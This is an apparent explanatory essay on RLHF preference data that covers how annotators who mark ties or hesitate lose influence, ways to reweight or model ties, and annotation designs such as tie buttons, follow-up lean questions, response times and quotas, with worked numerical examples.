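Standard training can do worse than D but never worse than D², provided the model is free to move any distance from its starting point:

| s | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
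| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Training usually has to keep the model close to its starting point. Under this constraint, the worst case for standard training can grow exponentially with s.

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices don't show how much people care. Someone who always picks A may love it or barely prefer it, whereas someone who picks it 60% of the time prefers it only slightly. In this model, wavering is the only sign of how strong a preference is, so a developer would learn the least about that strength from a panel of perfectly decisive annotators.

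These are worst cases, and real losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, with the higher-rated coffee always winning. When choices are that reliable, the theory sets no limit on distortion. They used Nash learning, an alternative to standard training which looks for a mix of options that no other mix would beat in a vote. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 when one mix served everyone, and 1.08 when the mix could differ between groups, such as people with more or less coffee expertise. Developers can partly avoid deciding who should count for more by adapting a chatbot to each user, but only if it has enough information about that user.

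### What annotators are there to do

Stakes, accuracy and efficiency support different weights, and the choice between them depends on why the developer is asking annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, like a small legislature, so that their decisions give the company a reason to act even if it disagrees.

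Coyne doesn't discuss hesitant annotators, but the roles have different implications for them:

| Role | One of Coyne's examples | What a tie may mean | Who should count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | The instructions don't settle the case | Whoever best predicts the designers' choice |
| Evidence about facts | Whether advice on a medicine's dose is correct | The case is close, or the annotator doesn't know | Whoever is most often right |
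| Evidence about a community's views | Whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is offensive | Part of the community is undecided | Nobody, if the sample matches the community |
| Authority | Whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election | A representative supports neither side | Nobody, as a starting point |

Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first row because OpenAI's team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The team hired annotators like Owen to apply its standards, so Owen could hardly complain that he was denied an equal vote. He would have reason to object if the company then presented the result as the public's view. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution, and warns that it can make a company's responsibility for its model appear to pass to the annotators.

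The crowd workers for Anthropic's early assistant are better seen as providing evidence, because the company let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If Anthropic wanted evidence about facts, leaving out the weakest preferences would be reasonable as long as they were less accurate than the rest. But if it wanted to know what a community thinks, leaving them out would hide how many people found the choice close.

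Equal weight is easiest to justify when annotators have authority as representatives of the public. A representative's vote counts because of whom they represent, and being decisive doesn't make it count for more. Coyne treats majority rule as the default but says the choice of voting rule needs further moral argument, and that minority groups may deserve more influence than their numbers would give them. Annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. Contractors whom a company has picked for agreeing with its researchers meet neither condition.

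Premise 5 therefore holds for some questions and fails for others, and a single request can contain both kinds. The likelihood that an 81-year-old who gets lost will crash is a matter of fact, so the doctor's answer should count for more than the careless rater's. Reasonable people disagree about how much of his independence to give up for other people's safety. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into parts like these and running each under the role that suits it. Petra's years as an examiner would then earn her extra weight only on the first part.

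### Whether a tie is consent

Someone might reply that hesitant annotators gave up their influence voluntarily. A citizen who stays home on election day can't complain if other voters decide the result, and Owen could have picked a side. This argument is convincing in some cases. If Owen marks a tie because he thinks people with more experience should settle the question, the developer respects his wishes by leaving him out.

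But a citizen who stays at home knows they haven't voted, while Owen may not know that the developer drops ties. If he marks similar responses as equal because the guidelines tell him to, he can reasonably expect his answer to count. A skip is closer to abstaining, though an annotator who skips because the form has no way to say "both have a point" hasn't clearly agreed to be left out either. Consent would be more plausible if Owen were told on screen that the other annotators would decide the pair without him, and could choose between that and recording a tie that counted.

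When annotators are paid per comparison, it is harder to treat a tie as a free choice, since they may press "equal" because spending another five minutes on the decision would lower their hourly earnings too much.

Even informed consent wouldn't settle the matter if Owen sat on a panel meant to represent the public. A citizen who stays home on election day gives up only their own vote, but Owen would represent thousands of users who might also have hesitated and who never agreed to let annotators like Petra decide.

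## Correcting the weights after labels are collected

A developer who wants hesitant annotators to count as much as decisive ones can try to correct the weights without collecting more labels. Training adds up one penalty per record, so doubling a record's penalty has the same effect as entering the record twice. Deciding which records to weight more heavily is hard because it depends on a guess about the missing answers.

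### Equal weight per comparison or per person

An annotator's influence on the scores grows with the number of comparisons they judge (n), their decision rate (d) and the multiplier on each of their records (m). Setting m to 1/d cancels the decision rate. In the car keys example, hesitant people like Owen pick a side half the time, so each of their choices would count twice. Setting m to 1/(n × d), or one divided by the annotator's number of records, also cancels n and gives every annotator the same total weight.

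Multiplying each group's votes by 1/d makes the decisive group's 38 votes count as 40 and the hesitant group's 30 votes count as 60. "Take the keys" then gets 28 + 21 = 49 of the 100 weighted votes, the same share it would have received if everyone had picked a side.

The corrected result is noisier because it relies more heavily on fewer people's answers. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision:

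effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of each answer. In the car keys example, 68 answers are worth about 62, which is a small loss. But if the hesitant people picked a side only 10% of the time, they would supply just 6 of the 44 answers, and each would have a weight of 10. A developer could cap the weights to limit the damage:

| Weights | Share for "take the keys" (true share 49%) | Effective sample size |
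|---|---|---|
| All equal | 65% | 44 |
| 1/d, but never above 3 | 59% | 35 |
| 1/d | 49% | 16 |

A correction can also add more error than it removes. With the original decision rates and a single pair of responses, weighting by 1/d helps only if the tilt is larger than about 2 points. In Elkjær and Wlezien's policy survey, the tilt was about 1 point. But a consistent tilt remains after noise averages out over many pairs, so correcting a much smaller tilt can help in a large dataset.

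Giving every annotator the same total weight loses more precision when a few people do most of the work, as in Anthropic's early project, where about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. Suppose 20 people supply 4,000 records each and 200 others supply 100 each. Equal totals cut the 20 people's share of the weight from 80% to 9%, but they also reduce the effective sample size from 100,000 records to about 24,000.

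Dividing each answer's weight by the chance of seeing that answer is an old method called inverse propensity weighting. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) tested it on simulated answers about musical tastes, based on real ratings from Yahoo. In one setting, it cut the average squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.56 to 1.08, but a measure of how well the system ranked the options rose only from 0.746 to 0.751. If reward models behave similarly, reweighting might change how far apart two responses score more often than it changes which one scores higher.

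The method gives the right answer on average if the developer knows the true propensities and none of them is zero. It cannot correct for an annotator who never picks a side, because that annotator leaves no records to weight.

### Different leans on tied comparisons

Weighting by 1/d, where d is the decision rate, uses the choices hesitant people made to estimate the ones they didn't make. If their preferences are different on the comparisons they tie, this can give a worse estimate than dropping the ties. Suppose the hesitant group chooses "take the keys" 35% of the time when it picks a side, but would choose it 60% of the time if it had to choose on its ties. The true overall share is then 56.5%. Dropping the ties gives 54.6%, while weighting by 1/d gives 49%.

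A single decision rate per person also hides differences between topics. Owen might pick a side on 90% of questions about computer code and 10% of questions about family dilemmas. If he sees equal numbers of each, his overall rate is 50% and all his choices get a weight of 2. Separate rates would give his choices a weight of about 1.1 on code and 10 on family dilemmas. A developer can calculate a rate for each topic, but then has fewer answers to estimate each one.

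### Matching the population

Survey researchers often weight groups instead of individuals. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to training data. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. In the paper's example, half the population seldom finds tweets offensive and half often does, but six of the nine annotators come from the first group and only three from the second. The weights are 0.75 and 1.5, so the developer can apply them by copying each label from the smaller group once. The resulting 12 labels carry about as much information as 8 independent ones.

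The researchers simulated such annotators for 3,000 tweets and trained classifiers on their labels. Unbalanced labels made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and copying labels restored their accuracy to about the level of a balanced group. A standard accuracy score barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying labels clearly helped only on tweets that people disagreed about.

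Population weights can't correct a difference within a group. If 40% of the people in every age group resemble Petra and 60% resemble Owen, weighting by age doesn't reduce the 5.6-point tilt. Eckman and colleagues allow groups based on behavior as well as demographics, so a developer could group annotators by decisiveness. But the population shares have to come from official statistics or surveys, and no census measures decisiveness. The developer could instead weight the data to match the mix of decisive and hesitant people among its own annotators, which in the car keys example amounts to weighting by 1/d.

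### Estimating the missing answers

Selection models, like the one Berinsky used for school integration, are meant to estimate the preferences of people who don't answer. They usually assume that the unmeasured influences on answering and on preference follow a joint normal distribution. They work much better when the data include a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they prefer.

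A developer could create such an influence by adding the message "Please pick a side if you can" to a random half of the comparisons. Suppose this raises the hesitant group's decision rate from 50% to 80%, and the share of its choices that favor "take the keys" from 35% to 44%. The extra choices must then have split about 60 to 40 in favor of taking the keys, so these people lean differently when they hesitate. The model still has to estimate the remaining 20% of answers. It also assumes that the message doesn't change anyone's lean, which might be wrong if people who feel pushed pick the first response.

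Research on training often avoids this problem by assuming that missing answers are random. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) models skipped feedback as "random missing supervision" when it tests how well a method works with imperfect human feedback. Random skips shrink a dataset without biasing it, so a method can pass this test and still fail when hesitant people skip more often and have different preferences from decisive people.

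### Models that include ties

Another approach is to change the formula so that ties have a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed such a formula in 1967, reasoning that a judge can't detect a difference below some threshold. It adds one number, θ (theta), to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ × exp(r_B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)

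If θ is 1, ties are impossible and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so they tie half the time when θ is 3.

Most applications use one θ for everybody. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), for example, models experts' comparisons of paintings with a single number for how readily they call two paintings indistinguishable. With a shared number, a tie from Petra counts as the same evidence about the responses as a tie from Owen, even though she calls ties much less often.

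Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *iSplit LBI*, gave each person their own threshold as well as their own scores. A person picks A if its lead over B, plus some random noise, exceeds the threshold, picks B if B leads by that much, and otherwise ties. In the Rao–Kupper formula, the threshold is ln θ. Suppose Petra and Owen both value A 1 point above B, but her threshold is 0.1 and his is 2:

| | Petra | Owen |
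|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 71% | 27% |
| Picks B | 25% | 5% |
| Ties | 4% | 68% |
| A's share of the sides picked | 74% | 85% |

The records look very different, but a developer can work backwards from them. If L_A is the log-odds of picking A, ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))), and L_B is the same for B, then

gap = (L_A − L_B) / 2 and threshold = −(L_A + L_B) / 2

For Owen, L_A is −1 and L_B is −3, which gives a gap of 1 and a threshold of 2. For Petra, L_A is 0.9 and L_B is −1.1, which gives the same gap but a threshold of 0.1. The model separates what people value from how readily they choose. In practice, nobody judges the same pair often enough to reveal these probabilities, so Xu and colleagues first estimate scores and a threshold for the whole crowd, then estimate how each person's differ from the crowd's.

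Owen's choices favor A more than Petra's do because he chooses only when one response's apparent lead exceeds his threshold. He would pick A 73% of the time if he had to choose every time, but only 68% of the time on the comparisons he ties. Weighting his choices by 1/d would therefore exaggerate his preference. A rival formula, published by Davidson in 1970, avoids this by assuming that hesitation never changes the ratio of A's wins to B's.

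The kidney pilot by McElfresh and colleagues allows a rough test of the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas. The losing patients got 16.6% of the votes under forced choice, and the coin-flip rate was 30% when participants had that option. From these figures, the Rao–Kupper formula predicts that the losing patients would get about 9% of the votes once the coin flips are dropped, while Davidson's predicts 16.6%. They actually got 11.3%, which is closer to Rao–Kupper. But the calculation treats all 15 cases as one and gives everyone the same threshold.

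A developer who wants to model individual annotators has to choose the right quantity to estimate for each one. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their choices fit everyone else's, then give near-random annotators less influence and consistent ones more. An annotator who picks A 55% of the time because they are torn therefore loses influence, as does one who isn't reading.

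The method in *iSplit LBI* has a similar risk. It assumes that most people have similar scores and thresholds, and it flags those who differ strongly as "abnormal users". It can flag an unusually hesitant person who doesn't disagree with anyone, and a developer who removes flagged users would make the imbalance worse.

### Ties that come from conflict

Threshold models assume that people call two responses tied because they value them about equally. Someone torn between accuracy and kindness can violate this assumption. Suppose the blunt response to the short story has three versions, each a little better than the last. Owen reliably picks the better of any two versions but calls each one tied with the kind response.

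No threshold fits these answers if noise is ignored. Each version must beat the one before it by more than the threshold, so the best must be more than two thresholds above the worst. But all three must also lie within one threshold of the kind response, so the best can be at most two thresholds above the worst.

The fitted model will be a compromise, such as one in which Owen is careless about the blunt versions or nearly indifferent between blunt and kind. Such conflicts may be common. In the larger kidney experiment, the model in which people hesitate between options of similar value was the best one for only 27% of those who used the coin.

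### Results from training with ties

Researchers have tested tie models mostly on computer-generated ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas to direct preference optimization, which trains an AI model without a separate reward model. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic quality scores as a tie.

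Adding these pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly higher-scoring version marked as the winner, made the translations worse. The tie formulas avoided this decline and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. Chen and colleagues set θ to 3 by assuming that equally good responses tie half the time, and did not estimate it from people's answers.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) calculates what happens when people who would have called a tie must choose. If they pick at random, the Bradley–Terry model underestimates the gap between the scores. For example, it learns a gap of about 0.77 when the true gap is 1 and θ is 3. The correction assumes that people pick at random. If people like Owen still lean towards A on their ties, as the threshold model implies, forced choice gives the right gap and the correction would make it too large.

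The team tried this correction on Anthropic's public dataset of human choices, which has no ties. A very small language model's accuracy at predicting held-out choices rose from 53% to 60% with the best θ. For a larger model, AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 54 to 56% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had two AI models mark ties, meaning pairs with two equally good responses, among the more than 160,000 pairs. Llama found 847 ties and Qwen found 3,553, so the amount of hesitation in the data depended on the labeler. According to AI judges, training with the tie formula did better as the share of tied pairs grew. Liu and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of human-labeled ties.

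*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that small AI models that could declare ties provided better training data than either large AI models or human experts who had to choose. The method also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", a distinction that is lost when ties are counted as half-votes. The training result is good evidence that forced guesses between near-identical responses harm training. But the human experts couldn't declare ties, so the result doesn't show that a tie formula would restore the influence of hesitant people.

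AI judges may also differ in how readily they declare ties. *EigenBench* (2025) has AI models judge each other's values. It fits a separate parameter for each judge's tendency to declare ties, along with parameters for what that judge pays attention to. The same approach would suit human annotators if each judged enough pairs.

### Feedback from users who seldom respond

Propensity weights could also correct feedback from chatbot users who choose whether to give it. In the invented example of the flattering chatbot, dividing the 20 thumbs-up by their 10% click rate and the 8 thumbs-down by their 1% click rate recovers the true split of 200 delighted users to 800 annoyed ones. But the 28 weighted clicks are only as informative as about 12 equally weighted ones, and the company doesn't know the two click rates because it can't see what the users who don't click think.

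Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tackled an even harder case, in which the only feedback is an action such as copying an answer. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. It trains one estimator for liking and another for acting. Suppose these put the chance that a user likes an answer at 70% and the chance that the user acts at 20%. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

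(0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.2) = 65%

Training then counts the answer as 65% liked instead of treating it as disliked.

The researchers simulated the copying on three public datasets with known true ratings. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 31% of the variation in preferences, compared with 12% when training treated every uncopied answer as disliked. Plain inverse propensity weighting explained only 6%, because it corrected for uneven copying but still counted uncopied answers as disliked. AI models trained with ImplicitRM's scores also did better on safety tests.

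ImplicitRM is provably unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but copy data alone isn't enough to check them. If half the users like an answer and a fifth of those copy it, the copy rate is 10%, the same as if a fifth like it and half of those copy it. The method also uses only the prompt and the response to estimate how likely a user is to act, so it can learn that people rarely copy casual conversation, but not that Petra copies far more often than Owen.

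### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, instead of reweighting answers in advance. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) examined MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a reward model for each group and then trains the AI model to maximize the lowest group's score. MaxMin-RLHF did poorly when the worst-off group supplied less than about 20% of the data, because that group's reward model had too little to learn from.

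Their own method uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common. On a film-review task where a simulated minority supplied 1% of the labels, it raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69. A model that knew the true preferences scored 0.81. On math problems, the method helped minorities of up to 10% but did slightly worse than the older method at 15% and 20%.

A developer could use decisive and hesitant annotators as the groups, but this is risky. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the worst-off group in their model is the one with the flattest preferences, meaning that it distinguishes least between responses. Hesitant people may have flat preferences, but so do people who click at random. If a group of random clickers has the same score for every response, and every group's scores average zero at the start, the best solution is to leave the AI model unchanged.

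Group-robust DPO, which the survey *RLHF* (2025) describes, has a related weakness. It keeps raising the weight of the groups with the largest average penalty. A group that splits 55 to 45 on every pair has an average penalty of at least 0.69, however well the model fits it, while a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The method could therefore keep adding weight to a group only because its choices are hard to predict. The survey reports that the method narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% on one benchmark, but demographic groups may differ less in predictability than groups sorted by hesitation.

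### Smaller gaps on subjective questions

A more modest aim is to prevent the reward model from making overconfident predictions on questions that divide people. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 for ten judgments on each training pair and turned them into a margin. Ten votes to none gives a margin of 1, eight to two gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. Training then requires a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the judgments agree more.

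To test this, three people estimated how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one right answer, it stayed at 0.80.

This method addresses overconfidence without giving any annotator more weight, and it doesn't require annotator identities. But it works only if the AI's judgments are split on the same questions as people's. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, models usually repeated the same advice even on dilemmas that split people evenly. A judge that consistent would assign too large a margin to some of the questions on which people are evenly split.

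### What the corrections require

Weighting by person requires a record of who made each choice, which the usual triple of prompt, winner and loser leaves out. A random code for each annotator is enough to calculate decision rates, but population weights also require demographic details, which can raise privacy concerns. Decision rates are sensitive too, because they could suggest that someone is indecisive, and an employer might use them in hiring. Publishing a weight with each record instead of a code doesn't fully protect annotators' privacy, since records with the same unusual weight probably come from the same person.

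The developer also needs enough answers from each annotator. For someone who picks a side half the time, the measured decision rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points after 20 comparisons and 5 after 100. Two such people could easily pick a side on 8 and 12 of their first 20 comparisons, which would give them weights of 2.5 and 1.7.

Moving each measured rate towards the average reduces this error. In Berens and Funke's study of postponed decisions, lasting differences between people accounted for 7.8% of the variation in single answers. If the same is true of annotators, these differences account for only about 63% of the variation in rates measured from 20 comparisons, and the developer should move each rate a little over a third of the way to the average.

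Weighting by 1/d loses little precision when ties are rare. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. If half the annotators picked a side 97% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the weighting would reduce the effective sample size by only about 1%. In close contests, where a tilt matters most, the median tie rate was 21.1%, so the loss would probably be larger.

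Annotators who know about the weights can exploit them. Given 100 comparisons, 20 of them political, someone who cares only about politics could mark the other 80 as ties and pick a side on the political ones. Each of those 20 choices would then count five times. Capping the weights or calculating a separate rate for each topic would limit this.

Careless annotators can gain influence without intending to. Suppose someone marks 40 of 100 comparisons as ties to save time and picks the longer response in the other 60. Weighting by 1/d makes those 60 votes for length count as 100. These errors may not average out, because careless annotators can err in the same direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the inconsistency in its data as "systematic and directionally biased".

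A developer could repeat some comparisons and give extra weight only to people who choose the same response again, but even people who are trying often don't. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Someone like Owen, who wavers because he cares about both accuracy and tact, could easily fail the test and lose the extra weight meant for him.

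## Asking for preferences in ways that capture hesitation

Reweighting can only use what annotators recorded. A developer planning to collect more data can also change the question so that hesitant annotators give more usable answers.

### A visible tie button

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) argue against it in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, an influential analysis of nine experiments from three household surveys. The option was most popular among people who had little education, put little effort into answering, or answered secretly instead of aloud. It was also more popular later in a survey. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question.

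Annotators work in private and may judge hundreds of pairs, so they will probably choose some ties because they are tired rather than unsure. A developer can check for this by showing the pairs in random order and comparing tie rates early and late in a session.

The household surveys date from around 1990, and newer evidence is more favorable to offering a "don't know" option. In their online policy survey, Elkjær and Wlezien also asked people who gave an opinion how sure they were. Those who had been offered "don't know" were surer than those who hadn't, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. This suggests that without the option, some people give opinions they hold only weakly. Krosnick and colleagues could still be right about consistency, since Owen might have the same slight lean every time. A forced choice may be enough if the developer only wants to know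 which response people favor, but a tie button also shows how many of them found the choice close.

Ties may also indicate how confident the people who picked a side were. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys. Across questions, the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half the variation in the other respondents' confidence. If annotation works similarly, a 60–40 result on a pair with many ties probably reflects weaker preferences than the same result on a pair with few.

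Letting people skip a question is a poor substitute for showing them a "don't know" button. Elkjær and Wlezien's participants almost never skipped, and Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* also reports that people skip much less online than with an interviewer. *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (2016) tested several formats in an online panel and found that the least information went missing when researchers offered no "don't know" option, allowed skips, and followed each skip with a polite request to answer. That format suits pollsters who want complete data, but developers who used it would no longer see who had hesitated.

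### Reasons for a tie

A single tie button mixes several kinds of hesitation. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies a voting site that records "both are bad" separately from ties. "Both are bad" made up 17.0% of votes and ties made up 18.7%, so a single button would have merged two groups of nearly equal size. The paper also attributes part of a rise in "both are bad" votes to stricter judges, and merged data would have hidden that change.

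Other projects use different labels. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, gave annotators the labels "both good", "both bad" and "incomprehensible prompt", but told them to use ties sparingly. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a single label for "both bad" and "cannot judge", which doesn't distinguish annotators who thought both responses were bad from those who couldn't judge them. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues reserved "neither response is valid" for egregious failures, so an annotator torn between two decent responses had to choose one.

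None of these label sets lets annotators say they are torn. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that some options are roughly equivalent and others incomparable, but a plain tie label doesn't separate the two. The type of request gives some clues about which one a tie reflects. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were 37% more likely on very easy requests and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. If two chatbots both correctly name the capital of Peru, the annotator has little reason to hesitate before marking a tie.

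When an annotator marks a tie, a developer could offer four labels to explain it: "both good", "both bad", "each is better in a different way" and "I'm not the right person to judge this". The developer would need to promise that choosing the last label won't affect the annotator's pay or access to work.

Changing the responses can also remove some ties. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) found that language models often produce sets of responses that express similar values. When models wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Annotators who compare such responses should have fewer ties from indifference, though they may have more from conflict.

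### Which way a hesitant annotator leans

After a tie, the form can ask, "If you had to choose, which way would you lean?" This records which way those annotators lean, which otherwise has to be estimated by reweighting. In the car keys example, the answers would add the missing 32 votes and bring the share for "take the keys" back to 49%.

The developer should store the lean in a separate field and keep the original tie. A model that includes ties can then use the tie, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can use the lean, and the developer can compare the results.

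Follow-up questions can distort answers as well as recover them. In *The effect of probing "don't know" responses on measurement quality and nonresponse*, Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017) warn that pressing people who say "don't know" can introduce measurement error. They propose a statistical model that separates the effect of the extra question from real differences between people who need it and people who don't. An annotator pressed for a preference might, for example, pick whichever response is on the left. Randomizing the positions stops this habit from favoring one kind of response, and a "no lean" option means people don't have to invent a preference.

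Repeating some questions is a poor check for guessing. Someone who leans towards A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For a 70% lean, this is 58%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The overall split across many hesitant answers is a better sign of a lean.

Annotators will also notice that marking a tie leads to another question. If they are paid per comparison, they may start picking a winner to avoid it. Asking a question of similar length after every choice, such as "How sure are you?", removes this incentive but costs more.

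### Strength and confidence scales

A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" lets an annotator record a weak preference without calling a tie. It also reintroduces response styles, such as a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

Stated strength added little in one direct test. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, whose annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. The team ranked these labels within each annotator's own answers, which limits distortion from personal rating habits. Using the labels raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Using agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points. Several plain answers may be a better guide to how close a question is than one person's rating, although they don't show how strongly any one person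 felt.

Questions about confidence have a different weakness, which is that they can't separate people well when nearly everyone chooses one of the top two ratings. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, people were "fairly sure" or "extremely sure" of 91% of their answers, and of 98% on abortion. The share fell to 79% on the estate tax, so a confidence question is probably most useful on difficult or unfamiliar topics.

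### Response time

A website can record how long each choice takes without asking the annotator anything. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how this could help even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. They use the drift-diffusion model. If b is a person's threshold for deciding and v is the strength of their preference for A over B, then

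P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

Choices alone can be used to estimate only the product of the decision threshold b and the preference strength v. Response times help separate the two, because a strong preference leads to quick choices. The method counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that shrinks towards zero for very slow answers, and averages the results. If everyone has the same threshold, the average approaches the population's true mean preference as the data grow.

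The team tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a small reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match) to those calculated person by person. Estimates from choices alone leveled off at about 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

The assumption of a shared threshold fails for people who are slow because they are careful. If thresholds differ, the method's estimate of b approaches the lowest one in the group, and Echenique and colleagues warn that such hidden differences are "not harmless". Suppose Petra and Owen prefer A equally strongly, but Owen's threshold is twice as high. Applying the method's formula with Petra's threshold gives:

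| | Threshold | True preference | Picks A | Average time | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Owen | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 | 0.06 |

Owen is the more consistent of the two, but the formula treats his slowness as near-indifference and estimates his preference at about an eighth of its true size. The paper suggests estimating separate thresholds for groups that the developer can observe. With enough answers from each annotator, the developer could estimate a threshold for each person, but this would give up the anonymity that makes the method attractive.

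Results elsewhere are mixed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that response times clearly improved learning on image-preference benchmarks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that they didn't help on MultiPref, perhaps because the recorded time also included rating the strength of each preference and justifying the choice. Longer responses also take more time to read, regardless of the annotator's opinion of them.

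*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add the most information to choices when preferences are strong. If two people both pick A nearly every time, their response times can show which of them prefers it more strongly. Response times help less with hesitation, when preferences are often weak or in conflict.

### More time, written reasons and discussion

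Extra time might let Owen work out what he thinks, or it might make him hesitate more. The students in Berens and Funke's study postponed far more decisions when they had plenty of time, but annotators usually can't postpone, so the effect on ties could be smaller.

Written reasons can show whether an annotator was torn or wasn't reading. About 44% of the comparisons in the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released come with explanations. But what annotators write depends on the instructions. HelpSteer3's instructions required annotators to write 10 to 50 words, begin with a sentence saying which response was better and by how much (unless neither was valid), and avoid phrases like "I think that". Under these rules, Owen would have to write a verdict before describing his doubts. A better prompt for studying hesitation would be "What is the best point in favor of each response?"

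Typing a 50-word reason at 40 words a minute takes 75 seconds, which could nearly double the time for a comparison. Asking for reasons only after ties, or on a random tenth of comparisons, would add much less time.

Discussion gives annotators facts and arguments they had missed, but it can also hide hesitation. The people in Krosnick and colleagues' experiments were more drawn to "no opinion" when they answered in secret, so some annotators may be reluctant to admit doubt in front of others. Suppose two decisive people on a panel of five favor response A and three hesitant people lean towards B. In private, B wins 3–2. If one hesitant person goes along with the decisive people during discussion, A wins 3–2, and the record shows no sign of doubt. The developer can guard against this by collecting private answers both before and after the discussion and keeping both.

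### Equal quotas

A quota for each annotator stops fast workers from supplying most of the data. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, each of 15,000 people in five countries saw 20 prompts chosen at random from 60, so each prompt had about 5,000 respondents.

The developer has to decide whether the quota counts comparisons or choices. If Petra and Owen each judge 100 comparisons, she supplies 95 choices and he supplies 60. If each must supply 60 choices, Petra stops after about 63 comparisons and Owen still needs 100. They then have equal weight without any reweighting, but Owen has done more work and should be paid for it. The data still doesn't show which way he leaned on his 40 ties, so a quota works best with a follow-up question that asks.

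Averaging each person's scores can keep people equally weighted when some answers are excluded. The survey's main analysis excluded choices of one default response, which left people with different numbers of answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then averaged each person's remaining scores, so someone with 12 usable answers counted as much as someone with 18.

### What each design costs

A tie rate of 30% is a reasonable basis for a budget. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, counted 29.4% in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations, although rates vary widely between projects. To get 1,000 clear choices, a developer then needs

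1,000 / 0.7 = about 1,429 comparisons

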